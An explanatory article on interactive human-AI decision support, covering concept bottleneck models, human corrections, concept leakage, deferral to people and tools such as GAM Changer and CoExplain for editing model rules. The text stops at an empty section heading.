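# Interactive human-AI teaming: correcting a model, choosing among its options, and whether decisions improve

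## From accepting or rejecting advice to working on it together

AI decision support is software that helps someone make a decision while that person remains responsible for it. Doctors use it to read medical images, lenders to assess loans, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most such systems produce one answer, which the person accepts or rejects. In interactive human-AI teaming, a form of decision support, the person can also correct part of the model, such as a feature it misread or a rule it applies, or choose among several options or lines of evidence that the AI offers.

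These designs are still uncommon, even in research. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles from 2013 to June 2023, classified how people and AI systems took turns in 131 experimental set-ups. In 67, the person saw the AI's answer alongside the case, before forming a view. In 28, the person made a first guess and then saw the AI's answer. Only nine let people adjust what the AI produced.

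### One skin image, several kinds of help

Suppose a doctor is looking at a photograph of a dark, flat mark on a patient's back. A model has labelled the mark malignant, and the doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy. Such situations are fairly ordinary. One trust in Britain's National Health Service began using AI to assess suspected skin cancers in November 2024. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* reports that the AI assessed 1,230 lesions in the first three months, and that an independent dermatologist reviewed 519 of those assessments before the service either discharged the patient or arranged an in-person appointment.

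Under recommendation-only support, the AI shows one suggested answer and the doctor accepts or rejects it. Other designs are usually judged against this baseline. If the doctor suspects that the model has misread the photograph, she can only reject the whole answer. Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, call this a "one-way interaction" because the user cannot give the model any input.

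Suppose the doctor can see which concepts the model detected in an image. A concept is a feature that people can name, such as "ulcer" or "scar". Dermatology suits this approach because dermatologists already describe lesions in a standard vocabulary. In *SkinCon*, Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) took 48 concepts from that vocabulary, and a dermatologist marked which appeared in each of 3,230 images. The researchers used 22 of the concepts to build a version of a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts first and then computes its answer from them alone.

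Each concept in the model has a weight. A positive weight pushes the answer towards malignant and a negative one towards benign. "Black" has a weight of 0.746, "purple" 0.489, and "patch", a flat discoloured area, −0.960. Suppose the model detects all three in the doctor's photograph. If each detected concept counts as 1, and we leave out the constant that the real model adds, the total is 0.746 + 0.489 − 0.960 = 0.275. Because the total is above zero, the model's answer is "malignant".

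But the purple is ink. Clinicians often mark a lesion before they remove it. In *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model in Classification of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, 39 of the 68 lesions carried a clinical marker such as a surgical pen mark. The doctor recognises the ink and switches "purple" off, so the total falls to −0.214 and the answer changes to "benign". This is an intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept value and the model recomputes its answer. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) gave dermatology clinicians images of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. Each concept had a slider running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the predicted label updated as the slider moved. Furby and colleagues note that a person can move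 a slider to fix a mistake or to find out what the model would have predicted had the feature been different.

Switching off "purple" is a local edit, which affects only one case. The model's weights stay the same for the next marked lesion. A global edit changes a rule and so affects every case. The "scar" weight in *SkinCon* is a good candidate for a global edit. It is −0.711, which pushes the prediction towards benign, yet Daneshjou and colleagues note that recurrent skin cancers can appear near the scar of an earlier removal. If a doctor moved that weight closer to zero, the change would affect the model's predictions for every later patient with a scar, for better or worse.

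The AI can also give the doctor several diagnoses to choose from, such as melanoma, seborrhoeic keratosis and an ordinary mole, instead of a single answer such as "malignant". Such a list is called a prediction set, and its coverage is the share of cases in which it contains the right answer. High coverage alone does not make a list useful. The reader study in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* drew on images with seven possible diagnoses, and a list of all seven would have had a coverage of 100% without ruling anything out. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a systematic review, includes tools that gave the three most likely diagnoses, a probability for each diagnosis, a single probability of malignancy, or similar images for comparison. According to *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), a shortlist is appealing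 because the person does not have to work out when to defer to the AI, as the design of the list already fixes how much is left for the person to decide.

Hypothesis-driven support goes further by showing evidence for and against possible answers without recommending one. A doctor who suspects melanoma might see that the black colour counts for it and the flat shape against it, then ask for the same account of seborrhoeic keratosis. Miller (2023) proposed this approach in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, arguing that people reach difficult decisions by forming and testing hypotheses, and that a finished recommendation does not fit that process. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) also argues for viewing AI as more than a second opinion, and points to recent tools that help people evaluate alternatives.

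### Measuring whether the doctor and the AI do better together

Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with AI support. In a made-up example, a doctor and an AI each classify 100 skin images as malignant or benign. The doctor alone gets 80 right and the AI alone gets 85. With the AI's recommendations, the doctor gets 83. She has improved, but using the AI's answer every time would have given two more correct results. Complementary performance is a stricter standard. It requires the team to be more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone, which here means at least 86 correct. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses "augmentation" for cases where AI assistance improves human decisions, and "complementarity" only for cases where the assisted person outperforms both the unassisted person and the AI.

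Suppose the doctor follows the AI on nine of the 15 images it gets wrong, which is over-reliance, and correctly overrules it on the other six. She also rejects its answer on eight of the 85 images it gets right, which is under-reliance. Her score is then the AI's 85, plus the six answers she corrected, minus the eight she spoiled, which makes 83. This arithmetic always holds when there are only two possible answers, so a person improves on the AI's accuracy only by correcting more answers than she spoils. That is difficult when the AI is good, because here she had only 15 answers to correct and 85 she could spoil.

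Miller attributes over-reliance to unwarranted trust and under-reliance to unwarranted distrust. He thinks many bad decisions of both kinds come from fixation, in which a person looks for evidence for one hypothesis without considering the others.

Overconfidence is a different kind of failure, which accuracy figures do not measure. A person is overconfident when her average stated confidence in her decisions exceeds the share of them that are right. If the doctor working alone was 82% sure on average and right 80% of the time, her confidence nearly matched her accuracy. If the AI's help leaves her 92% sure and right 83% of the time, her decisions have improved a little, but her judgement of them has become much worse. That matters in a clinic because a doctor who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague or order another test.

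### Why designers want interaction

The simplest reason is that people have information the model lacks. The doctor can examine the patient, ask how long the mark has been there, and recognise pen ink. Dutta, Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation*, argue for cooperation on expert problems on this basis, since the person may better understand the context in which the problem arises, while the AI can search far more information. Under recommendation-only support, the doctor can use her extra knowledge only to overrule the AI, which also discards everything else the model read from the image. An intervention lets her correct the one thing she knows is wrong and keep the rest. Dutta and colleagues add that when an AI returns only a complete solution, the person has no chance to correct course along the way.

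Designers also hope that active work keeps people thinking. Agreeing with "malignant" takes a doctor almost no effort, but to check a list of concepts she has to look at the lesion's colour, surface and edge, and to choose from three diagnoses she has to compare them. Gomez and colleagues relied on this mechanism in a bird-identification task, where participants had to examine the picture closely to describe the bird's visible features before the AI suggested a species. Miller argues that a recommendation takes away some of a person's control over the decision, which gives them less reason to engage with it, whereas a shortlist or a body of evidence leaves the judgement to them.

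Finally, a correction shows where the model went wrong, whereas rejecting "malignant" shows only that the doctor disagreed. If she switches off "purple" and the diagnosis changes, she learns that it depended on ink and has reason to doubt the model's answer on every other marked lesion. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, describe the general expectation that seeing and changing concepts should help people notice a wrongly detected feature and judge how easily the prediction would change. Furby and colleagues add that interventions may expose a bias in how heavily the model weighs a particular concept.

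### What could go wrong

All of this assumes that the person's correction is right, but people may change something the model had right. If some of the purple was in the skin after all, the doctor has turned a correct warning into a false reassurance. The new answer also looks like a second opinion that agrees with her, although she supplied the reading that produced it. The risk is presumably greater for people with less training. Gomez and colleagues stress that novices have a limited ability to tell good AI advice from bad, and a novice who cannot judge a diagnosis may not be able to judge a concept either, though this depends on the concept. Almost anyone can say whether a mark is black, but recognising telangiectasia (small widened blood vessels, another of the *SkinCon* concepts) takes practice.

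Checking concepts and comparing diagnoses also takes attention, and time that a busy clinic may not have. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to reduce the mental load on participants, and Furby and colleagues put their 22 skin concepts in a scrolling list so that only some were visible at first. But users cannot correct a concept that the designer leaves out, and they may not notice a misread concept far down a list. Gomez and colleagues describe a trade-off between deeper engagement and efficiency, and they expect the right balance to differ from task to task.

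The third worry is that taking part may raise confidence without raising accuracy. A doctor who has adjusted three sliders may feel that the answer is partly hers. She may also feel that she understands the model, when she has seen only how it responds to a few changes in one image. Miller raises a similar concern that people who engage with explanations can come away believing they understand more than they do. This is harder to guard against than the other two worries because the person has no sense that anything is wrong. The effort that makes the doctor look harder may also make her surer of whatever she concludes, which complicates the hope that active work keeps people thinking.

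### Where these designs came from

The idea of letting people correct a model dates to work in the early 2000s on interactive machine learning. In *Interactive machine learning*, a working paper from the University of Waikato, Ware, Frank and colleagues (2000) explored letting users build classifiers, the programs that sort things into categories. Fails and Olsen (2003), in a paper with the same main title, described Crayons, a tool for training image classifiers by painting on pictures. Knox reproduces their example in a set of course slides, *Interactive Machine Learning*. A user painted a few pixels as skin or background, saw that the classifier had mistaken much of a hand for background, painted over the mistakes and tried again. This produced a usable skin detector in only a few rounds. Each correction retrained the classifier, so its effect was closer to that of a global edit than an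 intervention.

Offering people alternatives owes more to planning software of the 1990s. Tate (1994), in *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan2*, described a person and a program jointly narrowing a set of alternative partial plans. Ferguson, Allen and Miller, in *TRAINS-95*, built a prototype that helped a manager with transport routes. They intended it for problems that "neither alone could manage", which is close to what researchers now mean by complementary performance. Tate, Dalton and Levine (1998), in *Generation of Multiple Qualitatively Different Plan Options*, displayed the alternatives in a grid with a column for each course of action and a row for each criterion. In their demonstration, an emergency commander on an imaginary island asks for a plan to evacuate injured people from three cities in clear weather, then adds a second column to see whether the plan would work in a storm.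 After news of an explosion and a gas leak, the commander splits the storm column in two and adds the repair work to one half. O-Plan generates the plans, while the commander sets the requirements and chooses the criteria for comparing them.

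## Letting people correct what the model read from a case

The doctor could switch off "purple" only because the skin model kept its reading of the photograph separate from its diagnosis. A concept bottleneck model has two functions. The encoder, g, takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and produces a list of concept values c. The predictor, f, turns that list into an answer, so the whole model is f(g(x)). An intervention changes some values in c and reruns only f, which has no access to the photograph.

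The encoder is usually a large neural network. The predictor is often a weighted sum, like the one in the skin example, so a person can follow its arithmetic.

### A sparrow with a missed stripe

Bogani and colleagues trained a model to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows by six visible features. Take four of those features and some made-up weights:

log-odds of Savannah = −1.0 + 1.8 (striped chest) + 0.9 (white throat) − 1.2 (warm-coloured eyebrow) + 0.05 (plain sides)

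Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of Savannah to the probability of Le Conte's, so zero means an even chance. The probability of Savannah is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

Suppose the bird is a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest, but the encoder detects only the white throat. The log-odds are −1.0 + 0.9 = −0.1 and the model narrowly favours Le Conte's. A person could then make any one of these changes:

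| Change | Log-odds | Probability of Savannah |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | 0.475 |
| Add striped chest | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Add plain sides | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| Wrongly add warm-coloured eyebrow | −1.3 | 0.21 |

Adding the stripe fixes the answer. Adding plain sides changes almost nothing, even if the bird does have them, because their weight is so small. The model already narrowly favored Le Conte's, the wrong answer, at 52.5%, and the mistaken eyebrow raises that to 79%. The concepts with the largest weights are the most useful to correct, but mistakes in correcting them also do the most harm.

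### Training the two halves together or apart

Developers can train g and f in three ways. In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from photographs, while f learns to predict the answer from concept labels that people supplied. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's output, so f can adapt to g's usual mistakes. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. When λ is small, a concept value can stop representing the concept it is named after if that makes the answer more accurate.

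Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared the three training methods on identifying 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 concepts, and on grading arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. Before any correction, joint training had the lowest error rate of the three on birds, at 19.9% against 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training. An ordinary network without concepts had an error rate of 17.5%. On the X-rays, all three methods were about as accurate as the ordinary network.

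Corrections helped the independent models most because their predictor was trained on true concept values, which are what a correction supplies. A jointly trained predictor learns from g's output for a concept such as "striped chest". That output may mix stripes with other clues to the species, in which case a true value is unlike the inputs the predictor was trained on. With λ set to 0.01, the joint X-ray model became slightly less accurate when it received correct values.

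The joint bird model also gained nothing from correction. Koh and colleagues suspected this was partly because its predictor took raw scores rather than probabilities, so there was no obvious number to enter for "present". They used the 95th percentile of the training scores. When they retrained the model to use probabilities, corrections worked better, but the error rate before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. A developer who chooses a model by its uncorrected accuracy may therefore choose one that people cannot usefully correct.

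### The 2020 result and its oracle

Interest in these models owes much to one finding from the same paper. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Every correction came from an oracle, a program that looks up the recorded value in the dataset, rather than from a radiologist. The experiment therefore measured what the model could do with perfect information.

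Koh and colleagues called their bird results optimistic for two reasons. They assumed that experts never misidentify a concept, and, because the original concept labels were noisy, they gave every bird of a species the majority's features. If most crows in the data had black wings, for example, they labelled all crows as having black wings. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that this labelling can cause errors when people correct the model on unusual birds. Most black terns in the photographs have black underparts, but a few have white ones. For those few, the model tended to get the species right only when it had the colour wrong, so correcting the colour could make it get the species wrong.

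*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used this bird dataset. It also points out that correcting a bird's features serves no clear practical purpose.

### Choosing which concept to ask about

No one will check 112 concepts for every photograph, so a system has to decide which to ask about. The simplest rule is to ask about the concepts the encoder is least certain of, those with a predicted probability closest to 50%. In the bird experiments by Shin and colleagues, this rule halved the error rate after 12 corrections, while choosing concepts at random required 43 corrections to do the same. An oracle again supplied the answers.

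Choosing by uncertainty alone, though, can waste a question on a feature that barely changes the prediction. Suppose the encoder gives plain sides a probability of 45% and a striped chest 30%, and the model counts both as absent. The uncertainty rule picks plain sides, but a "yes" would raise the probability of Savannah only from 0.475 to 0.49, while a "yes" to the stripe would raise it to 0.85. Multiplying each change by the chance of a "yes" gives an expected change of about 0.006 for plain sides and 0.11 for the stripe. The stripe is therefore the better question by a factor of about 20, even though the encoder's prediction for it is less uncertain.

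Shin and colleagues tested a rule of this kind. It calculates the answer with the concept present and with it absent, measures how far each is from the current answer, and weights the two distances by the probabilities that the concept is present or absent. The rule did best on the *SkinCon* images, though its lead over random choice was smaller than the gains on birds.

The third consideration is cost. In Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, the example is a chest X-ray. Almost anyone can spot a fracture or a medical device, an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and some findings need a radiologist. Their method gives each concept a score:

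score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

The system asks about the concept with the highest score, updates its answer and repeats until it has used up its budget. The developer tunes the three weights on cases held back from training. With five questions per case, the method improved accuracy by 5–10% over competing methods on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays.

A system can also learn more from each answer by grouping related concepts into one question. "What colour is the wing?" settles several yes-or-no concepts at once, and a person can answer it as easily as "Is the wing black?" Shin and colleagues also found that a fixed total number of corrections helped more when the system could use more of them on hard cases than when every case got the same number. This requires a batch of cases, such as a hospital's scans for the day, so a doctor seeing one patient could not do it.

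Most of these rules aim to improve the final answer, but a correct answer can still rest on a misread concept. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that consult concepts one at a time until they reach a diagnosis. Across five medical imaging datasets, 27.1% of the correct diagnoses from the strongest earlier method relied on at least one wrong concept. The paper's own method cut this share to 9.6%. It lets the encoder abstain when its prediction is uncertain, favours concepts that separate one diagnosis from another, and drops any that do not affect the result. A doctor who opens the concept list only when a diagnosis looks wrong would miss such errors.

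### Getting more from one correction

In a standard model, correcting one concept does not change the others, even those that nearly always occur with it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) gives the example of birds with black crowns, which usually also have black throats. Park's model learns a set of typical combinations of concepts and estimates how likely each one is for a given image.

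A made-up case shows how one answer can improve two concepts. Suppose two combinations, dark-headed and pale-headed, are equally likely. Dark-headed birds have a black crown 90% of the time and a black throat 80% of the time, while for pale-headed birds the figures are 10% and 20%. Before any correction, the probability of a black throat is 50%. If a person confirms a black crown, the probability of the dark-headed combination rises to 90% by Bayes' rule, and the probability of a black throat becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

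In simulated corrections on four datasets, this model gained more from each correction than the alternatives did. A mistake would probably spread in the same way.

A correction can also carry over to later cases. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) adds a memory to the model. When someone corrects what the model read from an image, the memory stores the correction with the encoder's internal summary of that image. If a new image's summary is close enough to a stored one, the model applies the old correction automatically. The model can instead use the memory to flag the new image for a person to check.

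On altered versions of the bird photographs, the memory raised accuracy from 64.8% to 69.1%. The gain came from a small group of images that resembled earlier mistakes, where accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. Further training of the model reached 74.7% overall but takes more computation. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so every stored correction was right. In practice, if a doctor made a wrong correction, the memory would apply it to similar patients without anyone checking it. Reusing corrections is therefore riskier than an ordinary local edit, though it still doesn't change the model's general rules.

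The distance that counts as "close enough" therefore matters. Steinmann and colleagues chose the largest distance at which reused corrections did not lower accuracy on known cases.

### Information that leaks past the concepts

A concept value often carries information about the answer beyond what its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Suppose no stripes are visible in two photographs, but the encoder gives "striped chest" a value of 0.4 for the Savannah sparrow and 0.2 for the Le Conte's sparrow. The values reflect some other clue, perhaps the shape of the head, and a predictor trained on such values can use the difference to tell the species apart. If a person correctly sets both values to 0, that difference disappears and the model may become less accurate.

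The obvious remedy is to round every value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the predictor, but this also discards real uncertainty, such as a 60% chance of a stripe on a blurred chest. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs and found that models with unrounded values leaked more, while models with rounded values were often less accurate and harder to train.

Their leakage score is the amount a predicted concept reveals about the answer minus the amount the true concept reveals. Any excess is information the concept should not contain. They also checked whether the evidence for each concept came from the right part of the image, and often it did not. High accuracy on both the concepts and the final answer could hide these faults, and most papers report only those two figures.

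Skirzyński and colleagues found the clearest evidence that leakage can ruin corrections. They generated pictures of two types of fictional robot, which differ in features such as foot shape. They had written the rule that separates the types, so they knew the true value of every concept. In one test, they used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, instead of people to label the concepts for training. The resulting concept bottleneck model was 71.9% accurate, but correcting its concepts perfectly lowered its accuracy to 53.6%, little better than guessing.

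To find the cause, they rounded each of the model's own concept values to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though this corrected no errors, because the predictor had been relying on the decimals. Developers increasingly use automatic labels because human ones are expensive, so this failure may be common in practice. It may also explain why Shin and colleagues found that corrections on the *SkinCon* images increased the error of sequentially and jointly trained models, whichever concepts they chose to correct. They suspected leakage there as well.

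A long list of concepts makes the problem worse. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the list is long enough, the predictor can recover nearly everything an ordinary network would use, even when the encoder produces random mixtures of image features. Such a model could display hundreds of plausible concept names and give accurate answers without the names meaning anything.

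Another remedy is to penalise the encoder during training for passing on extra information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that models trained this way leaked less and became more accurate with each additional group of corrected concepts. Checking for that steady rise is a useful test of any such model, because if accuracy stalls or falls as true values replace predicted ones, the predictor is using something other than the concepts.

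### Missing concepts and unusual images

Some designers deliberately let the model use information that its concepts don't capture, because their list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, kept only a quarter of the bird concepts. A standard concept bottleneck model identified 56.5% of the birds, while a concept embedding model identified 74.4%. The embedding model represents each concept by a long list of numbers, which leaves room for other details.

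Corrections cannot make up for a missing concept. In another of the robot experiments, the concept list covered only the foot types that appeared in the training pictures, and 40% of the test robots had other types. With every listed concept corrected, the standard model got 77% of those robots right and 92% of the rest. Skirzyński and colleagues also tried three designs that let extra information through, but none beat an ordinary network, even with perfect corrections.

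The extra information causes a different problem when an image is unlike those in the training data. Suppose an X-ray is grainy but still readable, and a radiologist sees a bone spur that the encoder missed. Her correction should help most in cases like this. But in a concept embedding model, marking the spur as present selects a list of numbers computed partly from the grainy image, so distorted details remain and can still cause a wrong prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Even with every concept corrected, their concept embedding models did much worse on noisy images than on clean ones. Standard models did not, because each correction replaced the concept's entire value and so removed the effect of the noise.

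Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed part and a part that depends on the image. It multiplies the image-dependent part by 1 − H, where H measures uncertainty about the concept and runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (as likely present as absent). Encoders tend to be less certain about unusual images, so the image-dependent part shrinks when it is least reliable. With corrections, MixCEM beat the concept embedding model by up to about 48% on noisy images and stayed competitive on clean ones.

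This remedy is only partial. When MixCEM used a quarter of the bird concepts and received no corrections, noise in 5% of the pixels cut its accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7%. Corrections did not always restore the accuracy it had on clean images, and an expert cannot correct a feature that the noise also hides from her. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) limits the leak differently, by having the model choose, based on the image, from a small, fixed set of predictors. In its tests on very noisy inputs, a model without such a limit struggled to recover even when every concept was corrected.

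### People who are unsure or wrong

A person may not be able to see the feature. If a bird's wing is hidden, many systems record "black wing" as absent by entering 0. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs where the encoder already had every concept right, and the error rate rose to more than seven times its original level. An interface should therefore offer "can't tell" as an answer and keep the model's own value when someone chooses it.

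People also make mistakes about features they can see. With the full concept list for the robots, Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who is right 80% of the time about every concept, and also used a language model that looked at each picture. The standard concept bottleneck model then had these accuracies:

| Concepts corrected per robot | Perfect corrector | Expert right 80% of the time | Language model |
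|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All uncertain ones | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert helped most when it made a single correction, and asking it further questions undid part of the gain. A likely reason is that the first question was about the concept most likely to change the answer, while later ones were about concepts that the encoder already read well. On average, a correction improves the reading of a concept only if the person is more accurate about that concept than the encoder is. A system designed as if people always answer correctly will therefore ask too many questions.

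The language model was also right about 80% of the time, yet its corrections made the robot model slightly worse. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers about knees, the gains swapped too. So the usefulness of a doctor's corrections depends on whether she is good at the concepts the encoder gets wrong, and her overall accuracy is a poor guide to that.

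Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a model to take this into account. For each concept, the model either gives its own value or asks the person. Training minimises a total that adds 1 for every wrong value, whoever gave it, and a fixed penalty for every question. The model should therefore ask only when its own chance of error is greater than the person's chance of error plus the penalty. If the model has a 30% chance of misreading a stripe, the person has a 10% chance and the penalty is 0.05, the model should ask, because 0.30 is more than 0.15. If the person has a 40% chance of error, the model should keep its own value.

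They tested the model on bird photographs, with simulated people whose errors reflected how unsure the dataset's original annotators had been. Handing concepts to these people brought no overall gain, but the model was selective about which ones it handed over. For one photograph of a sparrow, it handed over only five of the 112 concepts. These were sensible choices, because grass partly covered the bird's underparts and its back was barely visible. Some of the simulated answers were wrong, but together they corrected the predicted species.

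The model can also leave the final answer to the person, which helps when the concept list is incomplete. In a set of everyday photographs, the listed concepts were not enough to tell a deer from a cat. When there was no penalty for asking, the person and the model together were 98.4% accurate, and the model still answered about 82% of the cases itself. When the penalty was high, the model hardly ever asked, and accuracy fell to 82.9%.

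Pugnana and colleagues penalized asking a person about a concept as much as asking about the final answer, though they note that concepts should be easier to supply. Their method also has to learn from a record of the person's own answers. A clinic would need a record of each doctor's answers, including mistakes, and would have to update it as the doctor gained experience.

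## Letting people rewrite the model's rules

A global edit, such as moving the skin model's "scar" weight closer to zero, saves people from fixing the same fault repeatedly. But a bad edit causes new errors just as often, in patients the person who made it may never see.

### Redrawing a curve

The skin model adds up one fixed weight for each concept it detects. A generalised additive model works in much the same way but gives each feature a curve, so it can handle measurements such as age and temperature:

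g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The x's are the patient's features, each f is the curve for one feature, and β₀ is a constant. When the outcome is yes or no, the left-hand side is the log-odds, as in the sparrow example. Because the model only adds the curves together, a person can redraw the curve for age without changing the others.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool for editing these curves on screen. Each curve is a staircase, since the model divides a measurement such as age into bands and gives each band a score. A clinician draws a box around part of the staircase and can then level it, drag it up or down, replace it with a straight slope, set it to zero or make it rise steadily. The last option removes every dip while changing the scores as little as possible.

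The best-known argument for such a tool comes from a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. It learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk, probably because patients with asthma received earlier and more intensive care and so survived more often. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, it could turn away patients with asthma, a group that had done well only because hospitals admitted them.

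In GAM Changer, a user repairs the model by setting the score for asthma to zero, which represents average risk. As a made-up example, suppose a patient's log-odds of dying are −1.9, of which asthma contributes −0.4. Setting the asthma score to zero raises the log-odds to −1.5 and the predicted risk from 13% to 18%. Wang and colleagues call the edit conservative because asthma arguably should raise the risk above average.

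Testing the model on held-out records cannot show whether this edit is right, because those records come from the same hospitals, where patients with asthma got the same extra care. The unedited model will probably look more accurate on those records. The reason to make the edit is knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma, which the model's data do not contain.

The curve for age had faults too. The predicted risk jumped between 86 and 87, so the team replaced the steps from 81 to 87 with a slope. Past 100, the risk fell to about that of someone 30 years younger. That might reflect the hardiness of people who live so long, or just the small number of them in the data. The physicians did not want to risk depriving very old patients of care, so the team levelled the curve there. Across the 5,000 training patients' records loaded into the tool, accuracy fell by only 0.0004. But among the 28 patients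 the edit affected, the model now wrongly classed two survivors as likely to die. The tool also showed that these 28 patients were disproportionately female, since women live longer on average.

Some edits depend on which mistakes a clinician would rather make. In a model for sepsis in children, a physician raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure. Many of those readings were probably measurement errors, but the physician preferred a false alarm to a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that false alarms are the greater danger in prostate cancer screening, where they might lower the predicted risk instead.

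Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. They rated it 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, but the study did not test whether their edits improved decisions. They disagreed about what to edit. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score, and five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the score anyway, and one explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." A third left the pattern alone, and a fourth wanted to consult a finance expert first.

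### Turning a network into rules and back

Many experts think in rules, such as "a large house is expensive if it is also well built". A decision tree expresses such rules as a series of yes-or-no questions, each leading to another question or an answer. Neural networks are easier to improve by training but much harder to read. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoExplain, a tool that converts between the two so that a person can edit the tree and the computer can train the network.

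CoExplain shows what the network does by training a tree to copy the network's answers. In the team's user study, these trees matched the network on about 97% of cases.

The conversion back begins with the tree that the person has edited. Suppose her rule is that a house is expensive if its quality grade is at least 8 and its living area is at least 2,000 square feet. Each question becomes two artificial neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no". The "yes" neuron for area subtracts 2,000 from the area and gives a value near 1 if the result is well above zero, and near 0 if it is well below. The next layer combines the answers along each branch:

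p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)

The result is 1 if both answers are 1, and 0 if either is 0. When several branches lead to the same prediction, the last layer adds their values and caps the total at 1. The new network therefore starts out following the person's rule.

CoExplain can then refine her thresholds. Because each neuron's output varies smoothly between 0 and 1, training can adjust a threshold slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. CoExplain freezes everything else, so 2,000 might become 1,900 while the questions and their order stay the same. She can lock any threshold she is sure of.

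A more drastic option retrains the whole network and may add, remove or reorder questions. To keep the result close to what she wrote, training minimises three things together:

loss = error on the data + λ₁ × difference from her tree's answers + λ₂ × difference from her tree's structure

The difference in structure is the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other. She sets the two λ's with sliders.

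### Understanding, agreement and accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 people from a university, who worked on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Fifteen could only read the AI's tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 had CoExplain's help. For each task, the researchers supplied a guideline rule as background knowledge. They trained the AI on data with a different pattern so that it would initially conflict with the guideline.

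| | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed the AI's answer on heart disease, tree hidden | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Guessed the AI's answer on heart disease, tree visible | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on data matching the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes separating the AI's tree from the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| AI's accuracy on its original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
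| Editing time per task | none | 7.2 min | 3.4 min |

Understanding here means predicting the AI's answer, and people who could edit the rules did much better at this on all three tasks. But they were predicting a different AI from the other group, one that followed rules they had helped to write. One of them said, "I know the rule well because I created it." A predictable AI is useful, but this result does not show that editing helps people understand a model someone else has built.

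The edited models also agreed more closely with the guideline. The difference was clear in their structure, but the overall difference in accuracy on guideline data was not statistically significant. The researchers supplied the guideline, so these figures measure how well people could pass on a rule they had just read. Experts with beliefs formed over years of practice might edit quite differently.

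Hand editing lowered accuracy on the original kind of data by 19 percentage points, and CoExplain's refinements recovered about half of that. Some loss was unavoidable in this experiment, because a model that follows the guideline cannot also fit data that conflict with it. Which of the two accuracy figures matters more depends on the kind of case the model will be used on.

CoExplain users accepted about 90% of the changes it suggested. A pharmacy student accepted a new threshold for maximum heart rate because the numbers were unfamiliar. Another user wanted house prices to depend on the age of the house, but gave in after CoExplain repeatedly removed that factor. In cases like these, users may have been learning from the data or over-relying on the tool, and we can't tell which from the acceptance rate alone.

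### When people prefer a less accurate rule

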